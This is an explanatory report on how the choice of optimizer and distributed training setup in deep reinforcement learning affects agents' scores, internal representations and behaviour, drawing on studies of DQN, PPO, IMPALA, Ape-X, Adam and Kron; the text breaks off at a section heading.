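# How the optimizer and the distributed training setup shape what deep reinforcement learning agents learn

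## How an agent is trained, and where the optimizer and the distributed setup enter

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error. An agent, which is a program controlled by a neural network, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a text exchange, and receives a number called the reward in return. Training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

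People usually describe a deep reinforcement learning agent by its task and reward, but training it also involves an optimizer and a distributed setup. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, where a gradient lists how the training objective would change if each weight moved slightly. The distributed setup divides experience collection and learning among processes. Engineers mostly choose both for speed and stability. This report asks whether these choices also change what the agent has learned by the end of training: its internal representations, its behaviour and the goals it appears to pursue. There is a fair amount of evidence on scores, stability and representations, but very little direct evidence on goals.

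### Policy, return and value

At each time step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and gets a reward $r_t$ and a new state. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Their difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

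An on-policy method learns from data that the current policy produced. An off-policy method can improve one policy with data from another, such as an older version of the same policy. The distinction matters a great deal when several machines share the work, because data take time to travel between them.

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in a given state, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ this way on seven Atari games, with weights $\theta$ and the screen as input. Their Deep Q-Network (DQN) stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory. At each time step it draws a random minibatch of stored transitions, computes the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta)$ for each one, where $s'$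 is the next state, and takes a gradient step to reduce $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. To keep trying new things, it chooses all of its actions at random at the start and one in ten after the first million frames. Drawing randomly from the memory breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive screens, and storing transitions allows each one to be used in many updates. The method has to be off-policy because earlier weights generated most of the memory.

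Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of data without letting the policy run away from the one that collected it. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the recorded action under the new weights $\theta$ divided by its probability under the old ones, and $\hat{A}_t$ the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

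$$\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the given interval and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a good action a probability of 0.20. The objective rewards raising it to 0.24 and nothing beyond. For a bad action the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.16. The minimum keeps the penalty in place when the ratio has moved the wrong way, so the gradient can still pull a mistake back. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit on the policy change.

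Even with the clip, the optimizer affects how far the policy moves. At the first update on a new batch, every ratio equals 1 and the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, so the optimizer alone determines how far that update moves the policy. An optimizer with momentum also keeps moving the weights along earlier gradients after the clip has cut a sample's gradient to zero.

### From a gradient to a change of the weights

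Let $\theta_n$ be the weights after $n$ updates, $g_n$ the gradient of the loss on the current minibatch, and $\eta$ the learning rate, a small positive number. (PPO maximises its objective, so its loss is the negative of it.) Stochastic gradient descent, SGD, steps straight down the gradient:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\, g_n$$

Momentum replaces the current gradient by a running average $m_n$ of recent ones, which smooths out noise. The constant $\beta_1$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade:

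$$m_n = \beta_1 m_{n-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_n, \qquad \theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\, m_n$$

RMSProp keeps a running average $v_n$ of the squared gradient, separately for every weight, and divides by its square root. Its decay constant is $\beta_2$, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

$$v_n = \beta_2 v_{n-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_n^2, \qquad \theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\, \frac{g_n}{\sqrt{v_n + \delta}}$$

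Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, combines the two. It keeps both $m_n$ and $v_n$, as defined above, and corrects them before use:

$$\hat{m}_n = \frac{m_n}{1-\beta_1^n}, \qquad \hat{v}_n = \frac{v_n}{1-\beta_2^n}, \qquad \theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\, \frac{\hat{m}_n}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_n} + \delta}$$

Adam corrects both averages because they start at zero and are therefore too small at first. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first gradient gives $v_1 = 0.001\,g_1^2$, and dividing by $1 - 0.999$ restores $g_1^2$. Adam is still among the most common optimizers in deep learning, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025).

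Starting from the same weights and data, different optimizers can move the weights in different directions as well as at different speeds. Take two weights whose gradients hold steady at 10 and 0.01. SGD moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second, while RMSProp and Adam, once their averages have settled, move both by about $\eta$ per update. Thevalue of $\delta$ can also matter. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists default values for Adam of $10^{-5}$ for PPO and $10^{-8}$ for PQN, a Q-learning method that uses parallel environments and no replay memory. A weight with a steady gradient of one millionth would take nearly the full step $\eta$ with the smaller constant and about a tenth of it with the larger one.

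RMSProp and Adam scale each weight's update separately and ignore how weights act together. Kronecker-factored optimizers try to account for these interactions. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software package for studying networks that stop learning, describes one called Kron, which approximates the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond when weights change, including when pairs of weights change together. For a layer with a million weights, the full matrix would have a trillion entries. Kron approximates it by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, using an operation called the Kronecker product.

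Muon, a newer optimizer, also handles each weight matrix as a whole. It computes the momentum average of the matrix's gradients, then replaces that average with a nearby matrix whose singular values (its strengths along independent directions) are all roughly equal. The update is therefore about the same size in every direction, including those where the raw gradient was weak.

### The training loop, with one process and with many

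With a single process, an on-policy method such as PPO runs like this:

1. Run the current policy in the environment for a fixed number of steps. Record the states, actions and rewards, and the probability the policy gave to each action.
2. Compute the advantages from the rewards and the value estimates.
3. Split the record into minibatches and compute the gradient of the loss on one of them.
4. Let the optimizer change the weights.
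5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the whole batch, perhaps several times, then discard the data and return to step 1 with the new weights.

DQN differs mainly in that it keeps its data. The optimizer enters at step 4. The distributed setup determines which parts of the system carry out steps 1 and 3, and how much happens between those steps.

In the larger arrangement, many actors send data to one learner. An actor is a process that runs a copy of the policy in an environment and records what happens; the learner computes gradients from those records and updates the weights. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely copied version. Each actor fetches the learner's latest weights, plays a fixed number of steps, and sends the whole trajectory, with the action probabilities, to a queue. The learner combines queued trajectories from many actors into a batch, computes the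 gradient and applies the optimizer. The actors and the learner don't wait for each other, so the learner may update the weights several times while an actor is still playing with the ones it fetched.

That gap is the staleness of the data, or policy lag: the number of learner updates between the policy that produced a piece of data and the policy being updated on it. If an actor fetches the weights after update 1,000 and the learner uses its trajectory after update 1,006, the staleness is 6. Algorithms can compensate with an importance weight, the probability of an action under the learner's policy divided by its probability under the actor's policy. An action that the actor took with probability 0.5, and that the learner would now take with probability 0.25, counts half. (IMPALA caps these weights in a correction named V-trace.)

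An agent can train on old data even on a single machine. Mayor and colleagues give PPO's default as 8 environments of 128 steps each, with 4 passes over the resulting 1,024 transitions. With minibatches of 256, that makes 16 updates, the last of which uses data that are 15 updates old. DQN, which runs in a single process, uses much older data. It stores the last million frames and takes one gradient step per time step, so its oldest transitions come from hundreds of thousands of updates ago.

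### Four systems and the age of their data

The two facts about a distributed system that matter most here are which processes compute the gradients and how old the data can be when they do.

In A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, every actor is also a learner. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran up to 16 threads on one computer. Each thread plays a few steps in its own copy of the game, computes a gradient from them, and applies it without locks to weights that all threads share. A3C has no replay memory; its data is mixed because the threads are in different situations at any moment. The experience is therefore fresh, but a gradient can go stale because other threads may have changed the shared weights by the time it is applied.

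One-step Q-learning reached a reference score 24.1 times as fast with 16 threads as with one, averaged over seven games, which is more than the 16-fold increase in computation can explain. The one-step methods often needed less data as threads were added, which the team attributed to reduced bias in the updates. A3C reached the reference score 12.5 times as fast with 16 threads.

The same experiments show that the optimizer and the distributed setup are not fully separable. RMSProp's running average $v$ can be kept separately in each thread or shared by all threads, with the same update formula. Mnih and colleagues tested both versions and momentum SGD, using 50 random learning rates and initialisations per method and game. RMSProp with a shared average was least sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate, followed by RMSProp with per-thread averages and then momentum SGD.

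A2C is the synchronous version of A3C. All actors play with the same weights and wait for one another, and the system makes one update from their joint batch, so the staleness is zero. Schulman and colleagues found that it did as well as A3C or better. Its weakness, as Espeholt and colleagues point out, is that every batch has to wait for the slowest environment. IMPALA removes this wait, but its actors' weights lag several updates behind the learner's.

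Ape-X puts a replay memory between the actors and the learner. In the Atari version that Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) describe in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, 360 actors send about 12,500 transitions per second to a shared memory of roughly 2 million, while a single learner makes 19 updates per second. A transition stays in the memory for about 160 seconds, or some 3,000 updates. Actors fetch new weights only every 2.8 seconds, or about every 50 updates, so a transition can already be that far out of date when it arrives. These ages are upper limits calculated from the published rates, and the typical age will differ because the learner samples transitions with large prediction errors more often. The learner samples about 9,700 transitions per second, fewer than arrive, so many are never used.

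Ape-X also gives its actors different rates of random action, ranging from 40% of the time to less than 0.1%. The setup thus determines what kind of experience reaches the learner as well as how old it is.

| System | Who computes the gradients | How old the data may be |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | Every actor, from its own last few steps | Fresh, but the gradient may be stale when applied |
| A2C | One joint update while the actors wait | Zero updates |
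| IMPALA | A central learner, or several in step | Several updates |
| Ape-X | A central learner, from shared replay | Up to about 3,000 updates |

### The weights choose the next data

The optimizer and the distributed setup would matter less in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Two optimizers may update the weights differently, but the examples and their labels stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the network's current weights determine the agent's next actions, and those actions become training data.

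Mnih and colleagues gave a simple example in the DQN paper. If an agent estimates that moving left is the best action, most of its training data will come from the left-hand side. If its estimates then change so that moving right looks better, most of the data will come from the right. A small difference between two optimizers' updates can determine whether this switch happens. Suppose the estimate for "left" is 0.50 and the estimate for "right" is 0.49. One optimizer's update raises "right" to 0.495, and another's raises it to 0.51. The second agent now moves right whenever it reaches that state and trains on what it finds there. From then on the two agents learn from different data, and each further update can widen the gap between them.

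In Q-learning, the target $y$ that the network is trained to match also shifts with every weight change, because it includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value.

This kind of divergence need not last. If the game has one clearly best strategy, both agents may eventually reach it. Replay also dampens the feedback, because the data then come from a mixture of many past policies. When two agents trained online with different optimizers end up different, two explanations are always possible, and comparing final scores cannot distinguish them: the optimizers processed the same kind of data differently, or they led the agents to collect different data.

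### What a study can measure

Researchers call agents "different" when they differ in any of at least four things. The score is the average return, usually in the training environment or a similar one. The representation is the hidden-layer activations that encode the network's input. Behaviour is what the agent does in given situations. The behavioural goal is the objective the agent's actions appear to pursue, which researchers can infer only from situations where candidate objectives conflict.

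Much of the work on representations is about plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Yuan and colleagues call how to measure plasticity an open research question, and researchers track several indirect signs of it, two of which recur throughout this literature.

Feature rank estimates how many independent directions a representation uses. Feed the network a batch of states, write the activations of a hidden layer as a matrix with one row per state, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_q$. Mayor and colleagues take the smallest $k$ for which

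$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{q} \sigma_j^2} \ge 0.99$$

so that $k$ directions hold 99% of the variance. Definitions vary. *Plasticine* has a "stable rank" that uses the singular values without squaring them, and an "effective rank" based on how evenly they are spread. For a matrix with singular values 20, 1, 1 and 1, the three measures come to 1, 4 and about 1.7. A feature rank from one paper is therefore not comparable with a feature rank from another unless the formulas match.

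A dormant neuron is a unit whose average activation is near zero relative to the rest of its layer. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and the layer has $H$ units, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. The unit is dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a chosen threshold $\tau$. Mayor and colleagues print a simpler test, which counts units with an absolute activation below a small constant such as $10^{-5}$. The two can disagree: if every activation in a layer shrinks by the same factor, the relative score stays put while the absolute count may rise.

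Two agents with the same score may have learned different things. One of the A3C tasks was a maze game called Labyrinth, in which an apple was worth 1 point and a portal 10, and the trained agent averaged about 50 points. An agent can earn 50 by entering the portal five times, or by entering it four times and collecting ten apples. Watching the agents play would not be enough to tell what either is after, since apples and portals both give points. Testing this would require mazes where going for one means giving up the other. A score from the training mazes also cannot rule out goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

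Fewer experiments have measured agents that score equally but differ in other ways than the logic suggests. Mayor and colleagues come close with PQN. Running more environments in parallel barely changed its scores on Atari games, but mildly improved some network measures, including feature rank and dormant neurons. These differences are inside the network, and nobody can infer an agent's behaviour, let alone its goal, from its feature rank.

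## Replacing the optimizer while the algorithm and task stay fixed

The most direct way to find out an optimizer's effect is to replace it while keeping the algorithm, network and task fixed. Early studies of this kind compared scores, and later ones also measured the network's features. None of the experiments below tested agents in situations where two goals conflict, so they are evidence about scores and representations only.

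### Ten optimizers and nineteen learning rates

Henderson, Romoff and Pineau (2018), in *Where Did My Optimum Go?*, trained A2C and PPO agents with ten optimizers on five simulated robot tasks. Four of the robots have to run or hop (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), and the fifth, Reacher, is an arm that has to touch a target. For each optimizer they tried 19 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01, with ten runs of 2 million time steps per setting, for a total of 19,000 runs. All optimizers got the same ten pairs of random seeds, which fixed the networks' initial weights. The main measure was the average return over all training episodes, so both fast learning and a good final policy raised an agent's score.

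Most of the optimizers fell into two groups. RMSProp, Adam and two close relatives of Adam did best at low learning rates and broke down as the rate approached 0.01. Plain SGD and three others did badly at low rates and improved as the rate went up. SGD with Nesterov momentum, a version of momentum that corrects for where the next step will land, came somewhere in between. PPO on Walker2d is a typical case:

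| Learning rate | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 169 | 778 | 2,852 | 2,782 |
| 0.0002 | 251 | 1,173 | 3,069 | 3,041 |
| 0.001 | 764 | 2,020 | 716 | 781 |
| 0.003 | 1,430 | 2,315 | 417 | 485 |
| 0.01 | 2,058 | 1,707 | 193 | 235 |

At the lowest learning rate, Adam's return is 16 times SGD's. At 0.001 the two are about equal, and at 0.01 SGD's return is almost nine times Adam's. A comparison at a single shared learning rate could therefore have produced any of these three results. The same learning rate leads to different step sizes in the two optimizers because Adam rescales each gradient and SGD does not.

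A fairer comparison gives each optimizer its own best learning rate. Adam then averaged 3,041 on Walker2d and SGD 2,117. Much of this gap comes from Adam learning faster, since the gap was smaller over the last 50 episodes, where the best figures were 3,754 for Adam and 3,478 for SGD. On Ant, PPO's best averages were nearly equal, at 882 with Adam and 899 with SGD, though Adam's best came at the lowest rate in the grid, so a lower one might have been better. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation on Walker2d of more than 900 at both optimizers' best settings, so small gaps between averages are weak evidence that one optimizer is better.

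With A2C, even the best-rate comparison is unfair to SGD. In all five tasks, plain SGD got its highest average at 0.01, where the grid stopped. The momentum runs give an idea of what higher rates would have done. PyTorch, the software library that Henderson and colleagues used, adds up old gradients with fading weights and does not average them. With a momentum of 0.9 and a steady gradient $g$, the sum settles at

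$$g\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 10\,g$$

SGD with momentum at a rate of 0.001 should therefore behave much like plain SGD at 0.01. The published A2C averages bear this out closely:

| Task (A2C) | SGD at 0.01 | SGD with momentum at 0.001 | SGD with momentum, best rate | Adam, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 344 | 333 | 612 | 909 |
| Hopper | 528 | 536 | 767 | 834 |
| HalfCheetah | 90 | 85 | 1,101 | 1,603 |
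| Reacher | −39 | −39 | −20 | −25 |
| Ant | −310 | −312 | 597 | 822 |

SGD with momentum at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01 matches plain SGD at rates from 0.01 to 0.1, but only roughly, since momentum also smooths out noise. Over that range, the average on Ant rises from −312 to 597 and is still rising at the end. Adam keeps its lead on four of the five tasks, but a good part of plain SGD's deficit arose because the grid of learning rates stopped too low.

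Henderson and colleagues also varied the number of parallel workers and the number of steps each one took, while keeping the batch size constant. Lower momentum tended to work better when many workers took few steps each. This might mean that parallel data collection itself acts a little like momentum, but the trend was noisy and did not appear in every task.

### Two later comparisons of scores

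A year later, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN with SGD, RMSProp and Adam. They tested it on bsuite, a set of small tasks that each target particular abilities, such as memory, exploration, or coping with noisy rewards. RMSProp and Adam both beat SGD in every category, rather than helping with some abilities and hurting others. Adam was slightly ahead of RMSProp in most categories.

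SGD did particularly badly on tasks that test generalization or the scale of the reward. The scale tasks multiply all rewards by a factor between 0.01 and 100. In DQN the gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so rewards a hundred times larger make SGD's early steps about a hundred times larger, while Adam's stay about the same size. No single learning rate suits SGD across such a range. This is a practical weakness, but it is weak evidence of what SGD could learn with a suitable rate for each task. Osband and colleagues also tuned the optimizers coarsely, choosing each one's rate from three values (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) by its performance on the basic tasks and then using that rate everywhere. They attributed SGD's result to its probable sensitivity to the learning rate.

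In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, the largest of the three studies, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks to test over 50 design decisions. One was the choice between Adam and RMSProp, but they did not test SGD. They drew the optimizers' settings at random, trained three agents per configuration, and took the 95th percentile of the scores for each optimizer. This is about the best score a researcher could expect after trying 20 random configurations, and it gives both optimizers the same chance to be well tuned.

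The differences between Adam and RMSProp were small, and neither was consistently better. The learning rate had a very strong effect. Momentum helped Adam and possibly RMSProp a little. The small constant $\delta$ in the denominator made no visible difference in these tasks. Reducing the learning rate steadily to zero raised scores on four of the five tasks, but the gain was only large on Ant, at about 15%.

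The similar returns from Adam and RMSProp are unsurprising, since both scale updates using a running average of the squared gradient. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared only returns, not features or behaviour.

### A Kronecker-factored optimizer in deep networks

Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the choice of optimizer mattered much more in larger networks. They trained PQN agents on Atari-10, a set of ten games whose results closely track those on the full Atari benchmark. They kept the image-processing layers the same and varied the fully connected layers behind them, using three depths and three widths. The networks ranged from 2.4 million to 80 million weights, and they ran each setting with three seeds.

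PQN normally uses RAdam, a variant of Adam that limits the first updates while the running average of squared gradients is still unreliable. With RAdam, the deeper networks scored worse. Their gradients shrank to almost nothing, more of their neurons were dormant, and their feature rank fell. A test on image classification suggests that moving targets are part of the cause. Networks of every size learned well with fixed labels, but the deep ones could no longer recover when the labels were periodically reshuffled.

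Kron, the Kronecker-factored optimizer introduced earlier, replaces the plain gradient step by

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\, H^{-1} g_n$$

where $H$ is Kron's approximation of the Fisher matrix, which describes the curvature of the loss. Take two weights that do nearly the same job:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Increasing both weights changes the output a lot, but increasing one and decreasing the other changes it very little because the effects nearly cancel. For a gradient of $(1, 1)$, the formula gives a step of about $(0.53, 0.53)$, and for $(1, -1)$ it gives $(10, -10)$, which is 19 times as long. Adam would move both weights equally far in either case because it scales each weight's step separately. Kron can therefore make progress along combinations of weights that barely affect the output, where other optimizers move slowly.

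Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced RAdam with Kron in ordinary networks without changing the architecture. The agents remained trainable at every depth and width tested, and the shallow ones also improved. A second experiment used SimBa, an architecture designed for large reinforcement learning networks, on four tasks in which simulated humanoids and dogs walk, trot or run. As the networks grew, performance fell with AdamW (Adam plus a pull of the weights towards zero) but rose with Kron. This held for two learning algorithms, each with five seeds. The learning rate was 0.0001 for AdamW and 0.00005 for Kron, but equal rates would not have meant equal steps, just as with SGD and Adam.

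The paper's headline figures come from agents with changes to both the network and the optimizer, so they don't show how much the optimizer contributed. PQN improved in 90% of the 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83%, when it combined Kron with "multi-skip" connections, which feed the image features directly into every later layer. The PPO version also added layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, and improved in 84% of games, with a median gain of 31%.

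The learning rate may again explain part of the gap. While looking for other ways to make large networks learn well, Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried raising RAdam's learning rate about twelvefold on ten games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, this change alone gave an average of 0.16. Kron with multi-skip connections averaged 0.58, and each of the other single changes in the table averaged below zero. In one game, Kung-Fu Master, RAdam with the higher rate scored 1.36, while Kron with multi-skip connections scored 0.98. The team tested only one higher rate and otherwise relied mostly on default settings. Kron's advantage in deep networks looks real, but how large it would be against a carefully tuned RAdam is unknown.

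Kron is also slow. Training the largest network took 7 hours 42 minutes with Kron and 1 hour 27 minutes with RAdam, so RAdam could have processed about five times as much experience in the same time. The benefit doesn't extend to every optimizer that uses curvature. Shampoo, which also uses statistics for whole layers, did poorly in both PPO and PQN despite extensive tuning, and so did Apollo, another such optimizer.

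Part of Kron's advantage could come from better data, since an agent that plays better reaches more of the game. But Kron and the architectural changes together also generally improved results in offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a fixed dataset, so better data can't fully explain the combined gains. They reached near-optimal performance on a giant maze where most of the unmodified methods failed. However, these tests again changed the architecture along with the optimizer.

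### More evenly spread features

*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compared the features of PQN agents trained with Kron and with RAdam on Atari-10. Kron's features were substantially closer to an isotropic Gaussian distribution in nearly all ten games. In such a distribution, features vary equally in every direction and their values follow a bell curve, with few extremes.

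The team measured this with the SIGReg loss, which projects the features onto several random directions. Each projection gives one number per game state, and the loss compares the distribution of these numbers with a bell curve of mean zero and fixed variance. The loss is low when the distributions for all the directions match the bell curve.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues argue that such features help a network follow moving targets. Suppose the last layer is linear, so that the estimated action value is $w^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector and $w$ the layer's weights. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ describe how the features vary, and let $b = \mathbb{E}[\phi y]$ link them to the target $y$. The best weights at any moment are $\Sigma^{-1}b$. If $e$ is the distance of the current weights from these, and training follows the gradient continuously with $\Sigma$ fixed, then

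$$\dot{e} = -2\,\Sigma\, e - \Sigma^{-1}\dot{b}$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The first term shrinks the error and the second adds to it as the target drifts. In a direction where the features have variance $\lambda$, the error shrinks at the rate $2\lambda$, while drift enters with strength $1/\lambda$. Under steady drift the two balance at an error of $|\dot{b}|/(2\lambda^2)$.

With two directions of variance 1 each, the lag per unit of drift in $b$ is 0.5 in both. If the same total variance is split into 1.9 and 0.1, the lag is 0.14 in the strong direction and 50 in the weak one. The network would follow some changes in its targets almost at once and others hardly at all. The bell-curve shape also matters, because rare, extreme feature values can suddenly throw the weights off. A real agent's features change during training and its earlier layers are not linear, so the derivation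 gives a reason to expect an effect but doesn't predict its size.

The team then tested whether the shape of the features explained some of Kron's advantage. They kept RAdam and added the SIGReg loss, which directly pushes the features towards an isotropic Gaussian. This narrowed the gap to Kron considerably. The result fits the idea that Kron works partly by spreading out the features, but doesn't prove it, because the loss may help for other reasons. A further test would be to add the loss to Kron, where it should help little if Kron's benefit comes mainly from the shape of its features.

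The Kron and RAdam agents also played their own games, so some of the difference in their features may come from the screens they saw.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues report that neither Kron nor multi-skip connections reliably improve PPO, and that both can make it worse. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had found that PPO improved in most games with a package that included both, along with layer normalization. Layer normalization might have been essential, or the parts might work only in combination, and neither paper settles this. The evidence that Kron helps is much stronger for PQN than for PPO.

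### Does using curvature spread features out or compress them?

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that optimizers affect what neural networks learn, as well as how fast, in general and not only in reinforcement learning. If a loss has a single lowest point, all successful optimizers end up there and differ only in speed. But neural networks have many settings of the weights that fit the training data well, and the optimizer influences which of them training reaches. The paper argues that researchers should therefore judge optimizers by the kind of solution they produce, and design some to produce solutions with particular properties.

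A small example shows how two optimizers can fit the same data but produce models that predict differently on new inputs. A model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its only training example has inputs $(1, 0.1)$ and target 1. Both weights start at zero. SGD moves them in proportion to their gradients and ends at about $(0.99, 0.10)$. Adam moves both by the same amount and ends at about $(0.91, 0.91)$. Both models fit the training example perfectly, but on the new input $(0, 1)$, the SGD-trained model predicts 0.10 and the Adam-trained model predicts 0.91.

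Pascanu and colleagues support their argument with experiments on sequential MNIST, in which a network learns a series of tasks with images of handwritten digits. Networks trained with Shampoo had features of lower effective rank, meaning the features relied on fewer directions. Because these experiments are supervised, the difference cannot come from training on different data, as it might in PQN. For the same reason, the result may not hold for an agent that collects its own experience.

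This appears to contradict the Atari results. Shampoo and Kron both use information about how the weights in a layer act together, but one seems to compress the features and the other seems to spread them out.

The two studies measured different things, however. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves effective rank unchanged but changes the SIGReg loss, which compares the features with a bell curve of fixed variance. The loss can also fall without any change in rank if the features have fewer extreme values or an average closer to zero. So the lower loss under Kron doesn't show that its features had a higher effective rank. A lower loss does often accompany a higher rank, because features that match the bell curve vary equally in all directions, which gives them the highest possible effective rank.

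The tasks also differ. A network needs only a few directions to separate ten digits, and leaving the others unused may give it more room for the next task. A PQN agent has to estimate the values of several actions across a whole game while its targets keep changing, and the tracking argument implies that weak directions make this harder.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran Kron and Shampoo on the same Atari games with the same algorithms, and Kron did well while Shampoo did badly. The two optimizers work differently: Kron approximates the Fisher matrix, while Shampoo builds its correction from accumulated gradients. Since their performance differs so much, the features that agents learn with them could easily differ too.

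The findings are therefore compatible, but together they show that optimizers using curvature do not always spread features out. The evidence for more even features comes from one such optimizer, Kron, tested with one algorithm on ten games. To find out whether the optimizer, the task or the measure explains the difference, researchers would need to train the same networks with Kron, Shampoo and RAdam on both kinds of task, and report effective rank and the SIGReg loss for each.

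## Adam's running averages when the learning target changes

Each Adam update depends on running averages of past gradients. In reinforcement learning, these averages often come from a problem the agent is no longer solving, which can make Adam's updates several times larger than intended. Researchers have tried to prevent this by resetting parts of Adam's state or changing its constants. Some of these changes raise scores or delay a collapse in performance, but the evidence on why they help is mixed.

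### A sequence of learning problems

Later versions of DQN compute their targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the weights that the agent replaces with its current weights every $K$ updates. The target for each stored transition stays fixed between replacements. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) argue that value learning is a sequence of optimization problems, because each new target network defines a new loss.

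Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and the frozen target network values the next state at 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 5.95. After many updates the agent's estimate has reached 5.90, so the error is 0.05. The next target network values the same state at 8, which raises the target to 8.92 and the error to 3.02. The gradient is proportional to the error, so it grows about 60-fold from one update to the next.

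Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that the loss changes in this way even if the agent's policy and data stay the same. PPO has no target network, but its data, advantages and value targets change with each new batch.

### How large the updates can become

Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what a sudden jump in the gradient does to Adam. Take a weight whose gradient has been steady at $g$ for a long time. Adam's corrections for the first steps of training have worn off, so $m = g$ and $\sqrt{v} = g$, and the weight moves by the learning rate $\eta$ at each update. The gradient then jumps to $kg$ and stays there. With the usual constants, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the averages after $n$ more updates are

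$$m = 0.9^n g + (1-0.9^n)\,kg, \qquad v = 0.999^n g^2 + (1-0.999^n)\,k^2g^2$$

If $k$ is very large, the old gradient hardly counts. Ignoring the small constant $\delta$, the size of the update in units of $\eta$ is then

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} \approx \frac{1-0.9^n}{\sqrt{1-0.999^n}}$$

The first update is about 3.2 times the learning rate. Updates peak at about 6.6 times the learning rate on the twelfth step, then fall to 3.2 after 100 steps and 1.3 after 1,000. Over the first 100 updates, the weight moves nearly five times as far as it would with updates of normal size. Even a tenfold increase in the gradient gives a peak of 5.2.

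The overshoot comes from the mismatch between the two constants. At each update, $m$ takes 10% of its value from the new gradient, while $v$ takes only 0.1% of its value from the new squared gradient. The numerator therefore approaches its new level long before the denominator does. If both constants have the same value $\beta$, the formula becomes $\sqrt{1-\beta^n}$, which never exceeds 1.

A larger $\delta$ also helps when the gradients are small. If the gradient jumps from almost zero to 0.001, the peak is still 6.6 with $\delta = 10^{-8}$, but about 3.0 with $\delta = 0.00015$, the value Asadi and colleagues used for Adam in their main experiments.

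A slow $v$ also makes steps too small when gradients shrink. If a weight's gradient drops to a hundredth of its old size, its steps are still less than 2% of the learning rate after 1,000 updates.

Short bursts of large updates could affect what an agent does. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found that the preferred action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates.

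### Clearing Adam's averages

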